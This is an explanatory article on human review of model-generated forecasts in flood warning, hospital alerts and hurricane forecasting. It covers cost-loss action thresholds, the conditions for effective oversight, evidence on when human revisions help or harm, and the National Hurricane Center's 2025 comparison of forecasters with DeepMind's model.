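# Human review of machine-generated forecasts in safety-critical operations

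## From a model's forecast to a decision

Human review of machine-generated forecasts means that a person checks a model's prediction of a dangerous event before anyone acts on it. Weather services do this with computer forecasts of storms and floods, hospitals with alerts that a patient may soon deteriorate, and railway and pipeline operators with automatic warnings from their lines. A forecast here is a model's statement about a future or developing event, given as a value (a river crest of 11 feet), a probability (a 6% chance of flooding) or an alert. The reviewer checks the forecast and may confirm, change, dismiss or escalate it. The decision-maker, such as an official who closes a road or a doctor who starts a treatment, acts on it. Sometimes one person does both jobs.

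### The path of one forecast

The steps are easy to see in United States river forecasting because different people carry them out. According to NOAA, the parent agency of the National Weather Service, one group of staff at the service's River Forecast Centers prepares the rain, snow and temperature data for the river model, and a hydrologic forecaster produces the river forecast. Staff also use their judgement before the model runs. They check the rainfall observations for errors and, according to the National Weather Service, decide how many hours of predicted rain to feed in, from 6 to 48.

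A river forecasting model estimates how much rain the soil will absorb and how much will run off into creeks and rivers, and it outputs a forecast. In the review step, as described in the National Weather Service's *What Goes into a River Flood Warning?*, forecasters evaluate that output and modify it using local knowledge before they release an official version. In the hand-off, a local Weather Forecast Office receives the reviewed forecast and writes the flood warning. A road authority or an emergency manager reads the warning and decides what to do. In the verification step, staff compare the forecast with what the river did.

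Things go wrong at each of these links. In June 1996 the service predicted crests of 10 to 11 feet at three points in Story County, Iowa, but the water reached 13, 14 and 15.9 feet; a service official blamed a stuck river sensor, according to Iowa State Daily's *Faulty sensor causes NWS error* (1996). A gauge on the upper Daintree River in Queensland read two metres low during a flood, and Newsport's *Faulty flood gauge underestimates Daintree River level by two metres* reports the local mayor's complaint that residents had little warning as a result.

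Reviewers also failed to catch bad data in the Nashville flood of May 2010. According to the weather service's own report, summarised in Insurance Journal's *Poor Forecasting of Tennessee Flood Blamed on Bad Data* (2011), forecasters kept using a model that relied on late and inaccurate figures from the Army Corps of Engineers instead of two models that made more accurate predictions for the Cumberland River. They did so even though observations on the ground contradicted the model, and they didn't warn of major flooding in the city until after it had flooded.

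During Cyclone Gabrielle, the regional council's flood forecaster in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, took two hours to tell Civil Defence, the emergency authority, about an equipment failure. A later review also found uncertainty in the council's description of the flood risk. RNZ's *Cyclone Gabrielle* reports that the forecaster told the inquest an accurate forecast of the flood's size was unlikely in any case. If he was right, reporting the failure immediately would not have improved the forecast, but Civil Defence would have known two hours sooner how far to rely on it.

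### Whether the forecast is right, and what to do about it

A reviewer judges whether the forecast is right, but a decision-maker has to choose what to do, and that choice depends on costs that have nothing to do with the river. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) formalise this division in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*. In their framework, the forecaster chooses which warning to issue, the user chooses what protective step to take on receiving it, and the two face different potential losses.

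In practice, a warning can be partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Forecasters at the UK Met Office, the national weather service, use models as guidance but decide themselves whether to issue a green, yellow, amber or red warning, and each colour carries advice such as "be prepared" or "take action". Using two winters of rainfall data from Devon, Economou and colleagues compared the office's automatic first-guess tool, which proposes a colour, with a system that chose the colour with the lowest expected loss for a typical user. The office's tool issued fewer high-level warnings, and the researchers concluded that it may not suit risk-averse users.

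A reviewer causes trouble by adjusting a probability, without saying so, to suit a decision that belongs to someone else. A reviewer who believes the chance of flooding is 15% but reports 8% because road closures are unpopular has in effect decided to keep the road open, and the official who receives the 8% cannot know this. People also want different levels of certainty for different choices, so one adjusted probability cannot suit them all. At a live event that Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) ran, participants generally chose to leave a campsite at lower probabilities than they chose to go to the beach.

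### Four measures of a reviewed forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance of flooding, a flood follows about 30% of the time.

A forecast's skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. If guessing the usual seasonal level misses the river's height by 2 feet on average and the model misses by 1.5 feet, the model's skill is 25%. A well-calibrated forecast can still lack skill. For example, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of floods every day will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to flood.

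The other two measures describe the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of wrong forecasts that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate is the share of correct forecasts that the reviewer overrides, meaning replaces or rejects. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 forecasts are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60 of them has a catch rate of 60%. If the same reviewer also overrides 45 of the 900 correct forecasts, the false-override rate is only 5%, but those 45 errors offset three quarters of the 60 corrections. The net effect on harm may be better or worse than the net number of forecasts corrected, because a missed flood and a needless closure do different amounts of harm.

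Floods should follow forecasts of 6% about 6 times in 100, so a single flood does not prove that such a forecast was wrong. Reviewers can judge many forecasts together by measuring their calibration and skill. For a single case, they can ask whether the information available at the time pointed to a different decision.

### The action threshold

That last test requires a rule for when a probability is high enough to act on. The usual one comes from the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Let C be the cost of protective action and L the loss if the event strikes without it. Acting costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

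C < p × L, that is, when p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. Palmer and Richardson (2014) derive it this way in *Decisions, decisions…!* for users of the European weather centre ECMWF. They note that L can include human suffering as well as financial loss, provided someone is willing to put a number on it. This threshold applies only if protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only part, that part replaces L and the threshold rises.

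Take a road beside a river. Closing it for the night costs 20,000, and a flood that catches traffic on it costs 200,000, so the threshold is 20,000 / 200,000 = 0.10. (A ratio of one tenth is typical for users of weather warnings, according to Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.)

| Probability of flood | Expected loss if the road stays open | Cost of closing | Cheaper choice |
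|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,000 | 20,000 | Keep open |
| 0.06 | 12,000 | 20,000 | Keep open |
| 0.10 | 20,000 | 20,000 | No difference |
| 0.15 | 30,000 | 20,000 | Close |

The model gives a probability of 0.06, which is low enough to keep the road open. But the reviewer knows that an upstream gauge is stuck and that the river is higher than the model's input, and raises the probability to 0.15. Closing the road now saves 30,000 − 20,000 = 10,000 in expectation. Forecasters do have this kind of knowledge. After a flood alert in California proved to be based on false readings, the weather service said in KTVU's *Valley Water sensor recalibration leads to erroneous flood alert* that it had discounted the sensor because it knew the water agency was calibrating its equipment.

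If the reviewer had instead tripled the forecast from 0.02 to 0.06, the road would still have stayed open, even if the revision was correct. The same revision could change someone else's decision. A farmer who can move livestock uphill for 4% of the animals' value has a threshold of 0.04, and so should move them at 0.06 but not at 0.02.

Palmer and Richardson measured this dependence on the user in forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. They scored value on a scale where 0 is the value of knowing only the long-run frequency of such rain and 1 is the value of a perfect forecast. ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, which gives one answer and no probability, had no value for users with low or high cost-loss ratios. The centre's ensemble, a set of parallel runs that yields a probability, had more value at every ratio and was useful to a much wider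 range of users.

The saving of 10,000 depends on 0.15 being the better number. If the gauge was working and 0.06 was right, closing the road costs 20,000 to avoid an expected loss of 12,000, so the override adds 8,000 to the expected cost. The model's own figure needs the same caution. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a user who compares a stated probability directly with C/L as taking the forecast "at face value", which is justified only if the forecast is well calibrated.

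In that paper's example, a 10% forecast of rain prompts action from every user whose ratio is below 10%. This is sound only if it rains on about a tenth of such days, a condition that *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* makes explicit. Economou and colleagues found that raw ensemble frequencies were unreliable as probabilities and led to higher losses from warnings. Rodwell and colleagues address this by comparing C/L with how often the event has followed forecasts of that value. If floods have followed 12% of the model's 0.06 forecasts, the road should close at 0.06, whether or not a gauge is stuck.

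The rule minimises average loss, but an organisation may care more about avoiding a ruinous month. In a worked example with rare freezing days, Stephenson found that average loss was lowest when warnings went out on about 8% of the days without frost, while the risk of a very large total loss was lowest at about 23%. The rule also assumes that people act on warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, the probability that a warning leads to action. If the road crew closes the road after only 80% of warnings, the reviewer's correction is worth 8,000 instead of 10,000.

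*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) evaluates predictions of icy roads with the cost-loss model, but it reports the highest value attainable across many thresholds, not what any road authority saved at a threshold fixed in advance.

### Effective and nominal review

Review is effective when it lowers expected harm compared with using the model's forecast unreviewed. It is nominal when an organisation records it but it could not, or in practice does not, change outcomes for the better. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which gives organisations a reason to have review on record whether or not it works. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the danger with an imaginary hospital where doctors check treatment plans from a program named DocBot. Patients may trust the plans more because a doctor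 has approved them, even if the doctor has no authority to change them. (The example concerns diagnosis and treatment, not forecasting, but the defect carries over.)

What must be true of a reviewer for the check to work? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" and does not count.
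- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which risks are present and which action would reduce them. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any available course of action and follow it through, which requires attention as well as freedom.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

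On their account, a person who has all of the first three is morally responsible, so someone who lacks one of them cannot fairly be blamed for a missed error. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and what is enough in one setting may not be enough in another.

A review can fail any of these conditions and still leave a complete record, so an auditor with only the log would pass it. Suppose the log for the flooded road reads "0.06, reviewed 02:40, no change", with a signature. The reviewer may have spotted the stuck gauge but lacked causal power, because the software had already sent the model's figure to the road authority and offered no way to amend it. The reviewer may have lacked epistemic access, because the screen showed the probability without the gauge readings, leaving no way to tell that one gauge had not moved for six hours. The reviewer may have lacked self-control,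 being too exhausted at the end of a double shift to keep any attention on the screen. Or the reviewer may have had the wrong intentions, doubting the gauge but signing to avoid the report that every override required.

Sterz and colleagues reached their four conditions by argument, not by measuring reviewers. The conditions describe the reviewer rather than the result that defines effective review, so a reviewer might satisfy all four and still add nothing on a night when the model is right. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a review fails. They also bear on who should do the reviewing. Sterz and colleagues warn of a role conflict when the overseer is also the decision-maker, because the goals of the decision-making job can distort the oversight.

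*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways of doing so. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the river model stops running and a forecaster works out the crest by hand. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it, as the reviewer of the stuck gauge did. In synergy, the reviewer corrects the bad forecasts and leaves the good ones unchanged, well enough that person and model together do better than either would alone.

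Effective review, as defined above, falls between the last two. The reviewed forecast must be better than the model's own, but it doesn't have to be better than an unaided human's. Catching errors is therefore not enough if reviewers do as much harm by overriding correct forecasts. Even beating the model is hard when reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

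Gaube and colleagues also break oversight into parts that an organisation can inspect. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the reviewer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires someone able to act and an action that is feasible in the time left. When the group applied its framework to a hiring process, it found that two people could both be called overseers without either taking responsibility. The same risk exists wherever the reviewer and the decision-maker are separate.

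Their framework also includes what they call systemic oversight, in which people watch results over many cases and change the model or the procedure around it. For the river, this is verification. A night-shift reviewer can correct a forecast for a stuck gauge, but only someone with records from several winters can see that the gauge sticks every winter and have it replaced.

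## When a human revision improves a forecast

A reviewer will seldom improve a model's forecast without either information the model lacks, such as a report that a gauge is stuck, or knowledge of where the model fails, such as a steep tributary where it predicts flood crests too low. If the model always makes this error, an engineer should correct the model, but the reviewer's adjustment is useful until then.

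The new fact must also be strong enough to change the decision. Suppose the model gives a 2% chance of flooding and the road authority closes the road at 10%. In odds, these are 1 to 49 and 1 to 9. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears before floods than on other nights. Moving from 2% to 10% requires a ratio of at least 49/9, or about 5.4. If a colleague's remark that the river looks high is only twice as common before floods as on other nights, it raises the probability to about 4%, and the road should stay open. If the remark is based on heavy rain already included in the model, it shouldn't change the probability.

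### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the clearest case for an override in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a formula gives a probability of 0.90 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can recognise one, and it makes it almost certain that the professor will stay home.

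Most reasons for overriding a forecast are weaker than this. If the professor merely looks tired, the formula's estimate of 0.90 may still be right, because some of the people whose data produced it were tired too. Similarly, a nurse may be wrong to dismiss an alert because the patient looks comfortable, if many of the patients in the model's training records also looked comfortable before they deteriorated.

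Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every case, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Meehl concluded that the literature strongly favoured statistical prediction, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work.

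Later studies mostly supported his conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour, some of them about diagnosis rather than forecasting. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. People did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis, though in many others they did about as well as the formula.

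Most of this research compares a person's own prediction with a formula's and does not ask the person to revise the formula's answer, so it bears on broken legs only indirectly. The clinicians were free to consider exceptional cases, but any gain from doing so was usually too small to make them more accurate than the formula. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) addresses revision directly and concludes that clinicians who are allowed to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong changes than right ones.

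Human revisions can make good forecasts worse, partly because people's judgments are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to diagnose patients from a pool of 861. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians applied their own rules inconsistently. The study was about diagnosis, but a reviewer who reconsiders every forecast from scratch risks adding the same inconsistency to forecasts that were already good.

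### When experience deserves trust

Some experts recognise exceptional cases reliably. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, and Klein much of his on firefighters and other professionals whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them.

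Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions for some infections. Researchers found nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though the nurses couldn't at first say how. Interviews about particular cases revealed the cues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Share traders also have plenty of practice, but no public information reliably predicts how a particular share will do, so Kahneman and Klein put less trust in traders' hunches.

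Prompt feedback is hard to get for rare disasters. A forecaster who sees a major flood once in ten years has few chances to learn what comes before one, whereas hurricane forecasters find out within days where each storm went.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein recount the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, then examined their tongues without washing his hands between them. He was infecting the patients himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his intuition. Feedback can also make a correct warning look wrong. If a nurse escalates an alert and early treatment prevents the collapse, the nurse may mistake the alert for a false alarm and learn to dismiss the next one.

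An expert may be skilled at one part of a job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite evidence that weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail. An organisation choosing a reviewer therefore needs that person's record on the kind of forecast they will review. A reputation among colleagues is weaker evidence, because an experienced clinician can be more accurate than every novice on the ward and still less accurate than a formula. Confidence is also a poor substitute for a record, because people often feel surest when their evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

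### The arithmetic of net benefit

Human review can add more errors than it removes, because even a reviewer with good information will override some correct forecasts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no flood forecasts are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 30 and leaves 20. If the reviewer also overrides 4% of the 950 correct forecasts, that adds 38 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58.

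Review breaks even when the new errors equal the corrections:

950 × f = 30, so f = 30/950, or about 3.2%.

Here f is the false-override rate. More generally, if e is the share of forecasts that are wrong and c is the catch rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

f < c × e / (1 − e).

This condition gets harder to meet as the model improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct forecasts to override by mistake. In the table, only the model changes, while the reviewer's catch rate stays at 60% and the false-override rate at 4%.

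| Wrong forecasts per 1,000 before review | Wrong forecasts after review | Break-even false-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 112 | 15% |
| 50 | 58 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 44 | 0.6% |

An organisation that buys a better model and keeps its review procedure unchanged can therefore turn a useful review into a harmful one.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that each of the 50 wrong forecasts would have missed a disaster, causing 10 units of harm, and that each false override is a false alarm, causing 1 unit. Without review, the errors cause 50 × 10 = 500 units of harm. With review, they cause 20 × 10 + 38 × 1 = 238. The reviewer has added eight errors but cut the harm by more than half, and the break-even false-override rate rises tenfold, to about 32%.

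That reversal depends on how many of the false overrides dismiss a correct warning, which results in a missed disaster and a loss of 10. If 29 of the 38 did so, the false overrides would add a loss of 29 × 10 + 9 × 1 = 299, nearly cancelling the loss of 300 that the reviewer prevents. With 30 or more, the review would do more harm than good.

### Managers who adjusted sales forecasts

When a forecast is a value, a revision reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and by less than twice the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If the model predicts a crest of 10 feet and the river reaches 13, changing the forecast to 15 feet reduces the error, but changing it to 17 increases the error.

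Sales forecasting provides a large record of how often human revisions improve forecasts. For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and household products) and a retailer. Software produced a statistical forecast of demand for each product. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met and could change it to account for promotions, weather forecasts and other news. They changed more than 12,000 of the forecasts, or 19%. The manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed most of theirs, while the retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 8% in one product group and 14% in the other.

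The researchers had the original forecast, the adjusted forecast and the actual sales, so they could check whether each change had helped. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme values.

| Who adjusted, and in which direction | Error of the statistical forecast | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% |
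| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% |

Downward adjustments made forecasts more accurate in both groups, and upward adjustments made them less accurate. About half of the retailer's upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, compared with a fifth of its downward ones. The forecasts that the retailer's staff raised had a median error of zero before the adjustment, and afterwards the median forecast was 39% too high. The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), interprets this pattern as a sign of a general bias towards optimism.

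The manufacturers' upward adjustments look better when judged by the median error, which fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. Many of them seem to have helped a little, while a minority of very bad ones raised the average error. The lower median offers little reassurance to an organisation where a single large error can be a disaster.

Fildes and colleagues divided the adjustments at the median size and found that the larger ones went in the right direction more often. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the large ones did, compared with 55% of the small ones. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%, so the small upward adjustments were in the right direction less often than random guesses would have been. Larger adjustments also improved accuracy more on average.

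The researchers assume that people make large changes when they have reliable information and small ones, as a hedge, when they don't. This fits Meehl's argument, since a planned promotion is something like a broken leg, but a feeling that the number looks a bit low is not. The researchers suggest that staff leave the forecast alone when their information is weak. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of the harms of forecasting, describes the same weakness in managers who mistake random variation for a signal. But large adjustments also carried a risk, because the tendency to forecast too high grew with the size of the change.

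The problem persisted even though these managers learned the result within a week or a month, which sounds like the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein recommend. When a manufacturer's upward adjustment followed one in the wrong direction, it was also in the wrong direction 43% of the time. Fildes and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful adjustments while a display showed them that the changes were costing them money.

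The retailer's software also forecast poorly. Repeating the latest sales figure gave smaller errors than either the statistical forecast or the adjusted one. Upward revisions made the statistical forecast even less accurate, although a poor model should leave a reviewer plenty of room to improve it.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Newer experiments test people with far more capable systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

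Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that compares assisted staff only with unassisted staff will therefore tend to find an improvement, even where the AI alone would have done better.

The effect of human review on measured performance depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining the two produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

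In one set of experiments, people and an AI working together did better than either alone at one task but worse than the AI alone at another, although the design and the AI's accuracy were the same. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis they drew from the results.

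About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when confirming or dismissing an alert. In these tasks, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly change the result.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis, argues that the data justify less pessimism. It finds strong evidence that, when the AI gave explanations, human–AI combinations did better if participants also learned the correct outcomes. It interprets this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check how reliable the AI is. Many experiments may have given people too little chance to learn, so their results may understate what a trained reviewer can do. Kahneman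 and Klein's conditions are consistent with this, though the sales managers show that feedback alone does not guarantee improvement.

The year of the experiments also matters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The next synthesis gives no sign that this was the start of an improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

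Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes allow that second comparison. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. They also excluded simple predictive models, a category that includes many hospital risk scores, so the newer figure is less relevant to those scores than the older one.

Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person check the whole answer. In the 2026 data, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task compared better with the stronger partner working alone. That analysis was exploratory and can't show that the division caused the improvement. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed the division in advance. River forecasters already divide the work in part when they check the rainfall data before the model runs.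 Detecting a faulty gauge takes local knowledge, and a computer is well suited to calculating the runoff from thousands of readings.

### From sales and laboratories to floods and wards

Like these participants, reviewers in hospitals and flood centres have the final say, must pick out the few forecasts that need changing, and usually see the model's answer before giving their own. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. These reviewers therefore probably face the same risk of making good forecasts worse.

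The direction of reviewers' mistakes may differ between settings. Sales staff have reasons to hope for high sales, and Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 92% of product managers thought that office politics influenced their forecasts. A flood forecaster who expects blame for a missed flood may tend to issue too many warnings, while staff on a ward with no free beds may tend to issue too few. An organisation therefore has to measure its own reviewers' upward and downward changes separately.

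Access to information also differs. A person sorting bird photographs sees much the same image as the AI, so they are unlikely to know a decisive fact that it lacks. A nurse can talk to the patient, and a flood forecaster can telephone someone standing on the bridge. Reviewers with such sources could do better than the experiments suggest, provided they use them to find facts that the model lacks.

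The greatest difference is in how much harm errors cause. Most of the experiments score accuracy, and by that measure the reviewer who raised the number of errors from 50 to 58 failed, even though the harm in that example fell from 500 to 238. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that in high-stakes work it may be worth keeping people in the process even when the AI is more accurate on average, if those people reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors. Their meta-analysis did not measure whether people do this.

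## The record of weather forecasters

Weather services keep the best public record of what human review adds to a model, because they store both the model's output and the official forecast a person issued after seeing it. Staff can later score both against the actual weather. A forecast does not change a hurricane's path, so these scores avoid a problem with hospital alerts, which can look false when treatment prevents the event they predicted.

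The US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, scores its forecasts after every season. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the first year the center's forecasters used AI weather models in real-time operations.

### How the Hurricane Center makes and scores a forecast

While a storm is active, the center issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

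The cycle that starts at 12:00 UTC ends when the forecast goes out at 15:00. The main American global model, the GFS, doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00, so the center classes it as a late model. Forecasters instead use the 06:00 run, which software shifts so that its predicted position for 12:00 matches the storm's actual position. The shifted version counts as an early model because forecasters have it while they write.

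Cangialosi and colleagues compare the official forecast with early models, whose output forecasters see before they issue the forecast. The comparison therefore measures what forecasters add by revising that output, and can't show how well they would predict a storm without it.

Some of that guidance comes from consensus models, which combine the results of several other models. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, their average is 10 miles too far west. The center's HCCA model also weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct its biases. This is much of what forecasters do when they blend models by judgement, so comparing their accuracy with HCCA's is a demanding test of whether their judgement helps.

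After the season, staff compare each forecast with the "best track", the center's reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. If forecasters issued a special advisory between the regular ones, the center still scores the original forecast, so a late correction can't improve the score. The center also compares forecasts only on the same cases. Without that rule, a model that was offline during the hardest storm of the year would look better than one that ran throughout.

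The center also uses its past errors to draw the forecast cone on its public maps. It sizes each circle in the cone so that two thirds of its official forecast errors from the previous five years fall inside. In 2026, the circle for Atlantic forecasts three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles (about 176 km).

### Forecasters and DeepMind's model in 2025

A model from Google DeepMind was new in 2025. It uses patterns in past weather to predict what will follow from current conditions, whereas conventional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the model's training data as nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric records and the histories of nearly 5,000 storms. In 2025 the model produced 50 predictions at a time, and the Hurricane Center scored their average, the ensemble mean.

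The table gives average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles. A track error is the distance between a storm's forecast position and its actual position.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: HCCA | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
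| 48 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 121.3 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the forecasters beat HCCA at every lead time except 120 hours, though only barely on the first day. DeepMind's model beat the forecasters from 12 to 72 hours, and from 24 to 72 hours its average error was 15% to 18% smaller than that of the official forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues call this advantage slight, as it is on their skill scale, which measures improvement over a simple statistical baseline that uses no information about the current atmosphere. At 72 hours, the official forecast had a skill of 72% and DeepMind's about 77%. The baseline is off by almost 300 nautical miles at that range, which makes differences between good forecasts look small.

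In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters had one of their most accurate seasons on record, but DeepMind's model was more accurate for forecasts 48 to 120 hours ahead. At 96 hours, the model's error was 27% smaller than theirs.

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The 120-hour averages include only 59 Atlantic forecasts, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors, so they provide less evidence than forecasts of 59 separate storms would. The official forecasts' small lead over DeepMind at 120 hours is therefore weak evidence that they were more accurate. The gaps at 48 and 72 hours are harder to attribute to chance, because the model was ahead in both oceans.

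The forecasters outperformed the consensus models in 2025, but over 2023–25 as a whole, official Atlantic track forecasts were only about as skilful as the best consensus models. Some of the 2025 lead may have come from access to a better model. The forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions that year, but the center added the model to some of its consensus aids only in 2026, according to Dan Brown, its operations chief, in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

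Forecasters did better on intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed. In the eastern Pacific, their average error was smaller than DeepMind's at every lead time. In the Atlantic, the two were close. By the center's figures, DeepMind's error there was lower at only three of the eight lead times, from 36 to 60 hours, and tied at 72. These figures contradict Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), which credits DeepMind with beating the official Atlantic intensity forecast at most lead times.

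At 12 hours, the official intensity forecasts had errors about 14% smaller than DeepMind's in both oceans. A forecaster's extra information should help most at this range, because aircraft and satellites can detect a change in a storm's structure that a coarse snapshot of the atmosphere misses. Such a change matters a great deal over the next few hours. This explanation fits the figures, but the center did not test it.

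### Rapid intensification

A storm undergoes rapid intensification when its maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots (35 mph) in 24 hours. This can make a storm too dangerous for people who had planned to stay. Such cases are uncommon, and made up about 10% of all forecasts even in the 2025 Atlantic season, when their share was unusually high.

The percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure for rare events. Suppose a center issues 240 forecasts and rapid intensification follows 24 of them. A forecaster who never predicts it will be right 90% of the time. Another predicts it 20 times, with 12 hits and 8 false alarms, and misses the other 12 cases. That forecaster is right about 92% of the time, only slightly more often than the one who never predicts it.

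The critical success index separates them by ignoring the easy cases, in which nobody predicted rapid intensification and none occurred:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

A perfect score is 1. The second forecaster scores 12 / (12 + 12 + 8) = 0.375, and the one who never predicts it scores 0. Predicting it every time would catch all 24 cases but produce 216 false alarms, for a score of only 24/240 = 0.10.

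Cangialosi and colleagues applied the index to storms from 2023 to 2025 that intensified rapidly. In both oceans, official forecasts detected a larger share of these episodes of intensification than the models did and had a higher critical success index. This is the best evidence in the hurricane record that human revision helps with the forecasts that matter most.

The test somewhat favors bold forecasters because it covers only storms that did intensify rapidly, which leaves out false alarms about storms that never did. The index also gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, although they do different amounts of harm. Most of the sample predates DeepMind's model.

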